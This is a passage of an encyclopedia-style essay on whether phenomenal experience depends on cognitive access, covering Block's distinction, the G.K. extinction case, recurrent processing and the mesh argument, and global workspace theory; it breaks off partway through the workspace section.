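# Phenomenal consciousness and cognitive access: how experience relates to attention, working memory and reasoning

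## What phenomenal consciousness, access, attention, working memory and reasoning are

Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like for a person to taste, see, hear or feel something. *Consciousness science* (2025), a survey of the field by Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, gives the example of the mixture of bitter and sweet in a Negroni cocktail. The person drinking it can usually also attend to the taste, compare it with the last glass, work out that the barman added too much Campari, and tell him so. Cognitive access is this use of a mental content in attention, memory, reasoning and report.

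Experience and access nearly always occur together, and philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about why. Some think experience does not depend on access, so a drinker could experience a taste even if she could not think or speak about it. Others think a taste becomes an experience only by being available to thought and speech. Still others think that to experience the taste, she must be aware, in some sense, of her own state of tasting.

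### Block's distinction

The usual terms, phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness, come from the philosopher Ned Block. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) argued that the word "consciousness" covers several different things and that researchers switch between them without noticing. He admitted that he could not define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, so he pointed to it with synonyms ("experience") and examples such as pains and smells. He defined a state as access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He did not require the control of speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees could have access-conscious states.

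Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, reads "poised" as describing a disposition, meaning that the content is ready for use whether or not the person uses it. A driver who sees brake lights ahead could reason from them even if she doesn't. This readiness is cognitive accessibility, as distinct from cognitive access, which is actual use.

Block illustrates the distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access with a pneumatic drill. You are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that someone has been drilling outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, you experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. The example illustrates the distinction better than it shows that experience can occur without access. In *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, Block (1996) gives a similar example of a refrigerator whose hum one notices when it stops,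 and concedes that other readings are possible. One might have a moderate degree of both experience and access at first, until the noise drops below the threshold for access, and the degrees of the two may always match.

Block knew of no actual example of the opposite case, access without experience, so he imagined one based on blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and respond better than chance to stimuli in a part of the visual field where they deny seeing anything, but they have to be prompted to guess. Block's imagined "superblindsighter" prompts himself, so the knowledge that there is an X on his blind side simply pops into his thoughts, as the solution to a problem sometimes does. He could reason from this knowledge and talk about it, but the X would not look like anything to him.

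Even if the concepts of phenomenal and access consciousness differ, Block's 1996 paper allows that they may pick out one thing in the brain, just as "water" and "H2O" are different concepts of the same stuff. Conversely, a single term can cover two different properties. Block recalls the seventeenth-century Florentine experimenters who used one term for both heat and temperature. Source A came out hotter than source B when they tested whether each melted paraffin, but B came out hotter when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time. Church (1995), in *Fallacies or analyses?*, pointed out that Block therefore needed to show both that the concepts differ and that they pick out different properties. She doubted both, and suggested that the very idea of a phenomenal property is the idea of something to which we have a special sort of access.

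The distinction is still disputed. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose that phenomenality and access are two necessary conditions for a single thing, consciousness. A content must have a format that could feel some way, and some further process must take it up. If either is missing, they class the processing as unconscious. They hope this will reconcile theories that stress sensory processing with theories that stress cognition, each explaining one condition. The philosopher Ian Phillips replied in *In defense of a distinction* (2026) that anyone can restate Block's distinction in terms of conditions, and that the proposal builds the disputed answer into a definition. Phillips seems right. Even if everyone agreed to reserve the word "conscious" for contents that meet both conditions, one could still ask whether the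 sound of the drill felt like anything before noon.

### Attention, working memory and reasoning

*Methodological issues in consciousness research* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) lists "attention", "awareness" and "metacognition" among the terms whose meaning varies from theory to theory. Researchers who start with different concepts can therefore interpret the same result differently.

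Attention here means selecting some contents for further processing at the expense of others. It can be focal, as when you read one word on a page, or diffuse, as when you take in the layout of a landscape without picking anything out. It can be voluntary, as when you look for a friend's red coat, or captured by a stimulus, as when a light flashes and you turn to it. There is some evidence that effortful and stimulus-driven attention are separate abilities. *Working Memory and Executive Functions* (2025) describes a study in which gifted children did better than their peers on tasks that needed effortful attention, but no better on tasks where outside stimuli mostly guided attention.

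People who experience a scene without focal attention may still be attending to it diffusely, so such cases don't show that experience can occur without any attention.

Some psychologists use "attention" in another sense, for a limited resource that mental work uses up. In *Working Memory and Attention*, Oberauer (2019) finds good support for the idea that storing and processing information share such a resource, but little for the idea that perceptual attention and maintaining memories do. If he is right, looking hard at a display need not use up the capacity to remember it.

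Working memory is the small store that keeps contents ready for a current task, such as the digits of a phone number someone is about to dial. The usual estimate of its capacity is about four items. Experimenters often estimate capacity by showing an array of items, removing it, and then asking whether one marked item has changed. A standard formula that corrects for guessing is K = N × (H − F), where K is the estimated capacity, N is the number of items shown, H is the proportion of changes that people report, and F is the proportion of unchanged items that they wrongly call changed. If people shown eight items report 75% of changes and wrongly call 25% of unchanged items changed, K is 8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 4.

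George Miller noted in the 1950s that people could recall about six or seven "chunks", units into which they group material. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) examines whether the limit is four, seven, or dependent on what one counts. It is also unsettled whether working memory consists of a fixed number of slots or of a resource that people can spread more thinly over more items. These questions matter because the argument that experience holds more than working memory relies heavily on a small, fixed limit.

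Many models add a narrower focus of attention inside working memory. *Constraints on multi-item working memory access* (2025) describes these models as keeping a fairly broad set of task-relevant representations active and giving a few of them a privileged status. Only those few can directly influence other thinking and behaviour, so an item can be in working memory and still need a further step before the person can use it. The computational model in Oberauer's *The focus of attention in working memory* (2013) focuses on an item by strengthening the link between the item and the cue that retrieves it, rather than by placing the item in a store with limited room. The model reproduces findings that researchers, including Oberauer, had used to argue about how many items the focus can hold.

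The limit on working memory storage and the limit on attention also behave differently. When experimenters make some items worth more points than others, people remember the valuable items better and the rest worse, but the total amount they remember stays the same, according to *Getting value out of working memory through strategic prioritisation* (2024). Attention changes which items people remember better but does not enlarge the store.

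Reasoning is drawing inferences and making decisions from contents that are available to a person. Such a content can serve as a premise alongside whatever else the person believes and wants. A blindsight patient's information about an X makes his guess more likely to be right, but he cannot think "there is an X, so the experimenter must have changed the slide" until he has heard his own guess and believed it. For this reason, Block did not count such guesses as access.

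Report is narrower than any of these. Block's *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007) describes people with profound global aphasia, who have lost language altogether but clearly see, feel pain and make their wishes known. A fully paralysed person can report nothing, yet nobody supposes that paralysis ends her experience. Block therefore framed the debate in terms of cognitive accessibility rather than reportability. Mudrik and colleagues agree that report is an extra step, which memory or language may separately limit.

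### Constituting, causing, accompanying, indicating

"Experience requires access" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The constitutive claim is that access is part of what experience is, as hydrogen is part of water, while the causal claim is that access produces experience without being part of it. Block illustrates the causal relation with bananas, which need light and air to exist but are not made of them. In his brain example, experience requires blood flow to the brain, but blood flow is only a cause, whereas activity in the upper brainstem is more plausibly part of being conscious.

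A weaker claim is that access usually accompanies experience, perhaps because strong signals in the brain tend to produce both. Another claim, in a way weaker still, is that access is our only evidence of experience. This claim concerns what we can know, so someone who accepts it can remain agnostic about whether hidden experiences exist. Block attributes it to the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that availability for report and similar uses will always be the primary test of consciousness. Block contrasts it with David Papineau's view that experience can consist in a brain property only if that property is absent whenever people report no experience.

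Phillips states the constitutive claim precisely in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* (2018) as the "access hypothesis", which holds that a state is conscious only if its content is directly available to the subject, without further processing, for a wide range of tasks such as reporting, reasoning and acting. A stronger version would require the subject to actually use the content, and a weaker one would allow indirect availability. Evidence against the strongest version may not refute the other two.

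Claims about experience are easily confused with claims about access, as in an argument by Francis Crick and Christof Koch. They concluded that the primary visual cortex, V1, is not part of the neural basis of visual consciousness, because it has no direct connections to the frontal areas that control reasoning and decision. Block replied that if they meant access consciousness, the conclusion follows trivially, since access consciousness just is direct control of reasoning and action. If they meant experience, he argued, they also needed the premise that experience must feed directly into reasoning, which they had given no reason to believe.

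### The methodological puzzle

Block calls the obstacle to testing the constitutive claim the methodological puzzle. It goes roughly like this.

1. To find the neural basis of experience, researchers start from clear cases, in which people confidently say that they see something, and compare them with cases in which people say that they do not.
2. A confident report or a deliberate action is also evidence of access. So the clear cases of experience are all cases of access too, and the clear cases without experience lack both.
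3. The brain difference between the two groups may therefore contain the basis of experience, the basis of access, or both mixed together.
4. Now suppose that part of this brain activity occurs in someone who reports nothing. Perhaps the person has an experience she cannot access. Or perhaps the activity was never the whole basis of experience, and the missing part is what access would have supplied.
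5. To choose between these, one would need a sign of experience that does not depend on access. Every candidate sign earned its standing through the clear cases of step 1.

We do not know in advance whether our access to an experience is part of the experience itself. This problem does not arise for water, because nobody thinks that our access to water is part of what water is, so chemists can draw conclusions even about water that is too far away for anyone ever to observe.

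The patient G.K. illustrates the problem. After damage to his right parietal lobe, he had visual extinction. He could identify a single object on either side, but when objects appeared on both sides at once, he identified the one on the right and denied seeing the one on the left. Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned his brain while showing him faces and houses. They were partly interested in the fusiform face area, a region low in the temporal lobe that responds strongly to faces and seems to follow what people see rather than what is in front of them. If one eye is shown a face and the other a house, experience switches between the two every few seconds, and activity in this region rises with each switch to the face, although the images stay the same.

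When G.K. denied seeing a face on the left, his right fusiform face area still responded to it, and according to Block the response was almost as strong as when he reported seeing one. The evidence is somewhat more mixed than Block's summary suggests, because the first study found the face-specific response only at a lenient statistical threshold, though a later one found it clearly. *Neural correlates of consciousness*, a later account by one of the experimenters, adds that when G.K. did see the left-hand face, activity was higher in his visual cortex and in frontal and parietal areas of the undamaged hemisphere.

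Block distinguishes the core neural basis of an experience, which makes it an experience of a face rather than a house, from its total neural basis, which is everything that suffices for having it. G.K. may have had an experience of a face without access to it. Or he may not have had the experience, either because the fusiform face area is only part of the core basis, or because it is the whole core basis but something else in the total basis was missing. In all three cases, he would report no face. The extra frontal and parietal activity does not settle the question, because it can be interpreted as either the missing part of the experience or the access that lets G.K. speak about it.

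Block tries to solve this puzzle by inference to the best explanation, which means preferring the theory that makes most sense of all the data, including reports. He compares the puzzle with errors of measurement, which can be checked only with more measurements. Astronomers who get slightly different figures for the moon's diameter build models of the sources of error, test them, and keep what fits. Similarly, if psychological evidence suggests that people see more than they can report, and neuroscientists find a mechanism that would explain this, the fit between the two is a reason to believe that access is not part of experience. Block leaves G.K.'s case undecided and rests his argument mainly on memory experiments descended from George Sperling's, in which people say they saw every letter of an array but can name only about four.

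Phillips doubts that this avoids the circularity. According to Phillips, critics can accept everything an experiment meant to show experience without access reveals about what information the brain holds and for how long, but deny that the person experienced the information before accessing it. The same strategy works equally well against experiments meant to show that experience does need access, because those who think it doesn't can say that the cue or the delay changed only what people could retrieve from an experience they already had. In 2012 Block bet that scientists would settle the matter within ten years, but they have not.

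Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett went further and called the idea of experience without access unscientific, since no observation could confirm or refute it. Phillips thinks their conclusion is too strong, because their argument at most rules out experience that has no function at all. An experience that reasoning could not reach might still produce, say, an emotional reaction.

Inference to the best explanation can help decide between rival accounts only where they differ in more than this last step from information to experience. The rival accounts of G.K.'s case, as it stands, differ only in that step. Accounts of other experiments may differ in more, so each experiment needs to be judged separately.

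### Sensitivity, criterion and confidence

Much of the evidence comes from people's answers to simple questions such as "Was there a flash?" Signal detection theory separates two things that go into each answer: how well the observer can tell flash from no flash, and how much evidence she wants before she says yes. A hit is a "yes" when there was a flash, and a false alarm is a "yes" when there was none. The function z converts each rate into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity and criterion are then

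d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A d′ of 0 means the observer cannot tell the difference. A positive c means she is reluctant to say yes, and a negative c means she says it readily.

Suppose one observer says yes to 84% of flashes and 16% of blanks, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A second observer says yes to only 16% of flashes and about one blank in 750, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 2. The second observer denies seeing most of the flashes, but she is as good as the first at telling them from blanks.

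The formulas do not determine what the second observer experienced on the trials where she said no. She may have had a faint experience that fell short of her standard for saying yes, or her brain may have registered the flash without her experiencing anything. Phillips argues in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science* that there is no theoretically neutral answer, and that improving the measurements will not produce one until researchers agree on how sensitivity and criterion relate to experience.

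Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence tracks whether their answers are right. If two people each get 75% of trials right, one who is confident mostly when correct and hesitant mostly when wrong has high metacognitive sensitivity, while one who is equally confident throughout has none. A common measure, meta-d′, is the sensitivity (d′) that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence. Some researchers treat good metacognition as a sign of conscious perception, but others dispute the link because judging one's own answers may require abilities that experience does not require.

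### Why it matters

Block thinks the answer matters because the science of consciousness has a permanent limit if nothing can tell us whether access is part of experience. Researchers could never know whether a brain process they identified was the basis of experience alone or of experience together with the machinery for using it.

The other reason concerns patients who do not respond to anything around them. Many people feel that life in a persistent vegetative state is not worth living. Block thinks a family deciding about a feeding tube can reasonably care whether the patient still has a rich experiential life, even one she cannot access. He discusses a patient whom the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned in 2006, when she met the criteria for a vegetative state. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, and later walking through her house, different brain areas became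 active for each task, as they do in healthy people. The neuroscientist Lionel Naccache objected that the team had not collected any report from her of her mental states. Block answered that deliberately imagining something is as good a sign of consciousness as an outward movement.

Her case is easier in one respect, because a patient who understands a request and carries it out in imagination has cognitive access. Other patients show no sign of following requests even in the scanner. If experience requires access, and the test has not missed it, these patients have no experience. If experience does not require access, a negative scan leaves open whether they have any.

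## The view that experience does not depend on cognitive access

Ned Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme are the best-known defenders of the view that people can experience things without having access to them. Suppose you walk into a room where a dozen people are sitting round a table. On this view, you see all the faces in some detail almost at once. Attention then picks out a few, and working memory keeps them available for you to think and talk about. You experienced the other faces too, though you may never be able to say anything specific about them.

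Access still matters on this view, because it is how experience gets used. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) explains that functionalists identify consciousness with a role, while physicalists such as himself identify it with the biological state that plays the role. The global workspace theory, on which a content is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, fits the functionalist approach. Aspirin is a rough analogy for the physicalist one, since it is a molecule that does the job of a painkiller but is still aspirin when nobody has taken it.

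### Lamme's recurrent processing theory

Lamme has a proposal about which biological state this is. When an image reaches the cortex, signals first travel in one direction, from the primary visual cortex (V1) to areas that respond to more complex things. This feedforward sweep is enough for the brain to form quite detailed representations of colour, shape and motion. The higher areas then send signals back to the lower ones, which send them forward again. This exchange, which Lamme calls recurrent processing, amplifies the signal. Feedforward and recurrent processing can each stay within the sensory areas or spread to the frontal and parietal areas that control behaviour, so there are four cases.

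| | Stays in sensory areas | Spreads to frontal and parietal areas |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedforward only** | Features extracted, no experience | Can influence behaviour, as when a word flashed too briefly to see speeds up a later response, but no experience |
| **Recurrent** | Experience without access | Experience with access |

Lamme thinks experience begins with local recurrence, rather than with the spread to frontal areas, partly for a methodological reason. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, he objects to treating what people say and do as the gold standard that brain measures have to match. He wants the two kinds of evidence to count equally. One of his examples is a split-brain patient, whose cerebral hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. The patient says that he does not see an object on his left, but he can draw it with his left hand. Lamme thinks that our prior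 opinions about language decide whether we trust the patient's speech or his drawing, and that neuroscience should instead settle whether he saw the object.

The neural part of Lamme's case concerns where visual processing naturally divides. Some information in the brain can never reach the workspace, some could reach it if the person attended to it, and some is already there. Workspace theorists hold that only the third kind is conscious. Lamme replies that the second kind is much more like the third than the first. With recurrent processing, the visual system separates figures from their background and binds features such as colour and shape into objects, whether or not the result reaches the workspace.

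Block agrees with Lamme about which states are conscious but thinks this argument is incomplete, because any two things are alike in countless ways. Workspace theorists can point out that information waiting outside the workspace resembles permanently inaccessible information in that neither involves frontal activity. Block says that figure-ground separation and binding are the relevant similarities only because we already associate them with conscious seeing. I think he is right, which means Lamme's neural criterion depends on people's reports more than Lamme suggests.

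### Feedback from the motion area

Block's main example of recurrence is the experience of motion. V5, an area towards the back of the brain, is active when people see movement, and even when they look at a still photograph of a discus thrower in mid-throw. People with damage to V5 on both sides of the brain can lose the experience of motion and see a moving object as a series of stills. Stimulating V5 in monkeys changes their judgments about which way dots are moving.

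However, activity in V5 doesn't seem to be enough by itself for people to see motion. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex can make people see brief flashes of light, which are stationary if the pulse is to V1 and moving if it is to V5. Pascual-Leone and Walsh stimulated both areas so that the two flashes would overlap. When the pulse to V1 came about 50 milliseconds after the pulse to V5, people said the flashes were mostly stationary. A signal takes about that long to get from V5 back to V1, so the pulse to V1 probably disrupted the feedback.

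Silvanto and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real moving dots. They found when a pulse to V5 disrupted the perception of movement. A pulse to V1 also disrupted it, whether it came 50 milliseconds before that moment or 50 milliseconds after. The earlier pulse presumably caught the signal on its way up to V5, and the later one caught it coming back. A pulse to V5 another 50 milliseconds later had no effect. Block concludes that a single loop from V1 to V5 and back is the core neural basis of this kind of motion experience, the part that makes it an experience of motion rather than of something else.

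These are good reasons to think that the experience of motion needs feedback to V1. They are weaker reasons to think that this feedback is enough, given a general background of brain activity, because the participants were describing what they saw and so their frontal areas were active too. Block admits this and responds with the mesh argument.

### The mesh argument

The "mesh" is the fit between a finding in psychology and a finding in neuroscience. Block's 2007 argument goes like this:

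1. Visual working memory, on which report and reasoning depend, holds about four items.
2. In experiments descended from Sperling's, people experience the specific shapes of more items than that.
3. So experience has a greater capacity than access, and something outside the machinery of access must account for the difference.
4. The bottleneck in working memory is mainly in the prefrontal cortex, while the activity that gives visual experiences their content is, as far as we can tell, at the back of the brain.
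5. Some activity at the back of the brain is strong but does not trigger the frontal activity that access requires.
6. If such activity is enough for experience when it is recurrent, we have a mechanism that explains why experience has the greater capacity. If experience also requires workspace activity, we don't.
7. Other things being equal, we should prefer the theory on which the psychology and the neuroscience fit together. So access is not part of what experience is.

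In steps 1 to 3, Block claims only that the two systems are at least partly different, so they could still share some machinery. He uses the remaining steps to argue that the machinery of experience includes none of the machinery of access.

The evidence for step 4 comes largely from monkeys. Neurons in the upper sides of the prefrontal cortex keep firing while a monkey holds something in mind, and they fire less when it makes a mistake. Damage there impairs responses after a delay but not immediate ones. This area seems to maintain representations stored further back in the brain rather than store them itself. In people, damage to the frontal lobes, including lobotomies on both sides of the brain, does not seem to make colours duller or lights dimmer. Someone who thinks experience needs frontal activity can reply that these patients still had enough frontal tissue to answer the questions.

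For step 5, Block relies on the idea that groups of neurons at the back of the brain compete with each other, and that the winners trigger groups at the front, which compete in turn. In an experiment by Sergent and Dehaene, people watched a rapid series of items and rated how visible a number word was when it came soon after another target. They nearly always rated it as either fully visible or not visible at all, which suggests that the competition at the front has clear winners and losers. Block guesses that some groups at the back lose only narrowly.

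Kouider and colleagues found activity that fits this guess. They flashed lower-case words while people were busy with a task on upper-case words. Some of the lower-case words came between masks, patterns that make a word hard to see, and others had no masks right next to them. The unmasked words strongly activated visual areas but not the frontal networks, and the masked words strongly activated neither. People said they were aware of the unmasked words but could hardly identify them. Dehaene, Kouider and their colleagues call such states "preconscious" because people cannot report them. Block replies that calling them this assumes that experience requires access. But the participants did report that there were words, so they had access to something. The study shows strong visual activity without access to which word it was, but it doesn't settle the dispute over whether the participants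 experienced the particular letters.

The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2. Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, accepts that the brain briefly holds specific information about every letter, but he thinks people experience only something generic, an array of letters, until attention makes some of the specific information conscious. If so, there is no surplus of experience to explain, and step 6 loses its force. Block replies that people say they read their answers off an image they already had, and that they do not notice a vague image becoming specific when a cue tells them which letters to report. This is some evidence for step 2, but it would be stronger if we knew that people would notice such a change.

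Schlicht also questions the separation in step 4. Attention alters processing throughout the visual cortex, including V1, and the areas that control attention are largely frontal. Conscious seeing takes several hundred milliseconds, which gives frontal signals enough time to arrive, so it may be impossible to observe the back of the brain working alone. Block allows that frontal areas may almost always help to strengthen visual activity. He says this would make them a cause of experience and not a part of it, because a loop within the visual cortex or an electrode could in principle supply the same boost. That answers the objection in principle, but he cites no experiment in which the experience remained after the frontal boost was replaced.

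The argument predicts that the brain processes the items people fail to report in the memory experiments through recurrent loops. If the activity in G.K.'s face area also turned out to be recurrent, Block would count this as evidence that G.K. experiences the face he denies seeing. But critics could accept either result and say that recurrent processing can be unconscious.

### Narrow and broad accessibility

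In 1995, Block claimed that Sperling's experiment directly showed that people had experiences they could not access. One objection is that they could have accessed any of the letters, since they could name whichever row the experimenter asked for. In 2007, Block accepted this and made the weaker claim that people experience more letters than they can access at once. He treats this difference in capacity as a clue that experience and access depend on different machinery.

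To make the claim precise, Block separates two senses of "accessible". A content is narrowly accessible if it is in the workspace, where reasoning, memory and speech can use it without further processing. It is broadly accessible if it is in the workspace or could get there with a shift of attention. By analogy, the papers on your desk are narrowly accessible, while those in the filing cabinet next to it are only broadly accessible. Block argues that experience does not include narrow accessibility, whereas Dehaene and Naccache, who defend the workspace theory, identify experience with it.

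One might say instead that experience requires broad accessibility, which would fit the Sperling results without separating experience from access. Block thinks that broad accessibility is not sufficient for experience, because attention can amplify representations that everyone agrees are unconscious. This objection leaves open whether broad accessibility is one of several requirements for experience.

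The philosopher Tyler Burge argues against that weaker proposal too. An experience is an event that happens at a particular time, so he asks why my seeing red now should partly consist in the fact that I would later say "I saw something red" if someone asked. He seems right that the later statement is not part of the experience. But someone who thinks that experience consists in readiness for use can reply that the readiness already exists during the experience, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Burge's argument makes the proposal seem less natural but does not refute it.

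### Being aware of one's own experience

An experience its owner is unaware of can sound like a contradiction, and Block accepts that anyone who has an experience is in some way aware of having it. In 1995 he could describe this awareness only as a kind of "me-ishness" that experiences have. In 2007 he argued that we can explain it without supposing that people think about their experiences or notice them.

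He considers three accounts. David Rosenthal holds that a state is conscious only if the person has a separate, higher-order thought about being in that state. This would make experience depend on cognition. According to Ernest Sosa's deflationary account, being aware of your experience is trivial, because you experience your experience just as you smile your smile. The same-order account, which goes back at least to Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century, says that an experience is partly an awareness of itself. When you see a face, a single state presents both the face and, less prominently, your seeing of it.

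Block prefers the same-order account to Rosenthal's, though he thinks the deflationary one would serve his purpose equally well. A mouse can be conscious of cheese without noticing its own visual sensations or thinking about them. Newborn babies have little activity in the frontal areas that probably support higher-order thought, but Block sees no reason to think that their pain is less intense than an adult's. The same-order account also doesn't have to explain, as Rosenthal's does, why a thought about my pain would make the pain conscious when a thought about a teacup does not make the teacup conscious.

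Block distinguishes two relations, which the philosopher Joseph Levine suggested calling awareness-access and broadcasting-access. People have awareness-access to any experience of their own, and they have broadcasting-access to an experience when its content is in the workspace. Block applies this distinction to G.K. If G.K. experiences the face on his left, that experience belongs to the same visual field as what he sees on his right, so it is an experience for him and he has awareness-access to it. He denies seeing the face because he lacks broadcasting-access.

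Schlicht finds it strange for Block to say that G.K. has no access to the face if he is aware of both the face and seeing it. Uriah Kriegel, a leading defender of the same-order account, says that a cognitive process unites an experience with the subject's awareness of it, which suggests that the account involves more cognition than Block can allow. Schlicht also calls awareness-access ad hoc, because it has no apparent effect on G.K.'s mental life and the only sign of it would be activity in his brain.

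The babies and the mouse give Block some independent reason to want a kind of awareness that does not involve thought. But they don't help with G.K., who can think and talk and says that he sees nothing there. The deflationary account would avoid the clash with Kriegel, because it does not add any awareness beyond the experience itself. But "G.K. is aware of his experience" would then mean little more than "G.K. has it". The original worry about experiences that seem to be nothing to their owners would remain.

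### Could anyone study experience without access?

Cohen and Dennett argue in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* that theories like Block's and Lamme's are unscientific, and they support this by imagining a "perfect experiment". Surgeons isolate the parts of a patient's brain that process colour, so that these areas respond to colours as before but cannot send signals to higher areas. Everything else works normally. The patient looks at a red apple, recognises it as an apple, and says he sees no colour. If red used to agitate him, it no longer does, since even a vague feeling of tension would be a form of access.

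According to Cohen and Dennett, Block and Lamme have to say that this patient experiences red, because his colour areas do everything their theories require. Cohen and Dennett ask what would count against these theories if his sincere denial does not. Connecting a loudspeaker to the colour areas would not let them report anything unless they could also select a thought and put it into words, and then they would have access. Cohen and Dennett do not require outward behaviour for consciousness, and they count a completely paralysed person as conscious if he can still attend to things and remember them.

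It isn't clear that Block has to say the patient experiences red. He thinks an experience needs a wider neural background, so nobody would expect a face area kept alive in a bottle to have experiences. He also says a subject cannot be so fragmented that an experience is not *for* the subject. A cut-off colour area might fail either condition. But Cohen and Dennett could change the example so that the surgeons leave the colour areas connected to this background and to the rest of the visual cortex. Block would then have to accept that the patient experiences red or say what was still missing.

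His more general reply is that reports are where research on consciousness starts, but other evidence can overrule them. People with Anton's syndrome are blind but say that they can see, and we don't have to believe them. When critics objected that this attitude would allow lampposts to be conscious, Block answered that we should attribute experience only where the best overall explanation requires it. I find the comparison with Anton's syndrome only partly helpful, because we have plenty of evidence, apart from any theory of consciousness, that those patients cannot see. In the perfect experiment, the only reason to doubt the patient is the theory we are trying to test.

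The charge that nothing could refute these theories still goes too far. If people clearly described a moving object while their visual cortex showed no recurrent processing, Lamme's claim that experience needs recurrent processing would be false. But a person's denial of having seen something cannot directly refute his claim that local recurrent processing is enough and, given the methodological puzzle, cannot prove the rival claim that experience requires access. Schlicht, who otherwise rejects Block's view, points out that the argument could even work against Cohen and Dennett. If science can study consciousness only through cognitive functions, then any part of consciousness beyond those functions is beyond science, but it does not follow that no such part exists.

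### Explaining experience and cognition separately

Some supporters of integrated information theory hold that experience is separate from cognition but accept that the two nearly always go together in people. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious if its parts affect one another in a way that makes the whole irreducible to its parts.

Proponents of this view accept that purposeful behaviour usually needs experience. In some experiments, people rate what they saw on a scale from no experience, through a glimpse, to a clear experience. In studies that use this scale as its designers intended, people who report no experience do no better than chance at saying what was shown. Patients with severe brain injuries provide similar evidence. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. About 95% of patients who show purposeful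 behaviour at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes, have the high complexity scores typical of conscious people.

The same theorists think that experience can occur without cognition. Some advanced meditators describe a state of vivid awareness with no thoughts, objects or sense of self. If their reports are accurate, people can have experiences while they are not thinking about anything. But the meditators can report the state only afterwards, and they remember it well enough to describe it, so it does not show that experience can occur without being accessible.

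They also think that experience and cognition need different kinds of explanation. We can explain cognition from the outside, by working out how the brain turns inputs into outputs. To explain experience, they start from features they think every experience has, such as being unified and being *for* the person who has it. They then ask what a physical system would have to be like to have these features. This leads them to look for experience in the back of the cortex, roughly where Block and Lamme look, though for different reasons.

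Anyone who holds that experience does not depend on cognitive access must explain why the two go together. In computer simulations, simple artificial creatures that evolve under limits on energy and wiring tend to develop highly integrated networks, especially in complex environments, because such networks fit many functions into few units. According to integrated information theory, highly integrated networks are also the ones that can be conscious, so evolution would have produced experience while selecting for useful behaviour. The simulations support the claim that integration is useful, but they do not show that it makes a system conscious, and the explanation depends on both. The explanation is simpler if experience consists in availability to cognition, because the contents we experience are then just the ones we can use.

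## The view that experience consists in availability to cognition: global workspace and attention-based theories

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the best-known theory of this kind, the global workspace theory, in 1988. He took the idea partly from early artificial intelligence, where independent programs shared their results on a common "blackboard". On his account, the brain has many specialised processors that work at the same time, mostly unconsciously. One might recognise faces while another locates sounds. They share results through the workspace, which holds very little at once but sends whatever it holds to all of them. A content is conscious while the workspace is sending it out. Dehaene (2026), the neuroscientist who has done most to develop the theory, still summarises Baars's model this way, with a single coalition of processors feeding the workspace at any moment.

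Baars thought the workspace was mainly a diffuse system that runs from the brainstem through the thalamus. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, object that this account does not distinguish being conscious at all from being conscious of one thing rather than another. In 1998, Stanislas Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed a different network, made up of neurons with long axons that link distant parts of the cortex in both directions. These neurons are densest in areas such as the prefrontal and parietal cortex, but are also found in many other areas.

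### From parallel processing to broadcast

Suppose you are reading a novel and some toast begins to burn. According to global neuronal workspace theory, your brain has to do several things before you consciously smell it.

The processors that identify smells, read words and keep you upright work at the same time, and they can do a great deal without consciousness. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before each number, the experimenters flashed another one, hidden from view by masks. People answered faster when the hidden number was close to the visible one. If the hidden number called for the right hand, the motor cortex began to prepare a right-hand response. So people processed the hidden number far enough to begin preparing a movement, using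 a rule they had just learned from the instructions.

Dehaene and Naccache conclude that a process can run unconsciously if the brain already has a pathway for every step, however complicated the steps are. People can recognise a face unconsciously even though it takes a lot of computation. Most people have to make a conscious effort to subtract 8 from 21, though this takes very little computation.

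Attention then amplifies some of this activity. Workspace neurons send signals back to the processors that represent the smell, strengthening their response. Workspace neurons keep producing patterns of activity, partly at random, and the patterns that suit the person's situation and goals last longer. This process selects what to amplify without a decision-maker inside the head. A sudden or important stimulus can also capture attention unconsciously, which is how you can notice burning toast without watching out for it.

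The smell has to compete with the novel, because an active group of workspace neurons inhibits the others. If the smell wins, it sets off ignition, a self-sustaining loop in which the workspace neurons boost the smell processors, whose stronger signals help keep the workspace neurons active. Dehaene and Naccache think this requires at least about 100 milliseconds of fairly stable activity. They illustrate ignition with a small simulated network, in which a chain of processors passes a signal forward and one of them has a two-way link to a workspace. A short burst of input travels down the whole chain and fades. A slightly longer burst makes the activity jump to a high level and stay there. A stimulus may therefore affect the brain but be too weak to become conscious.

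Ignition broadcasts the smell to the systems for perception, action (including speech), long-term memory, evaluation and attention, so you can say that something is burning, remember the toaster, and get up. The information stays in the processors that worked it out, where the other systems can use it, and is not copied onto an inner screen. The main difference from higher-order theories is that you don't need to represent your own state of smelling to experience the smell.

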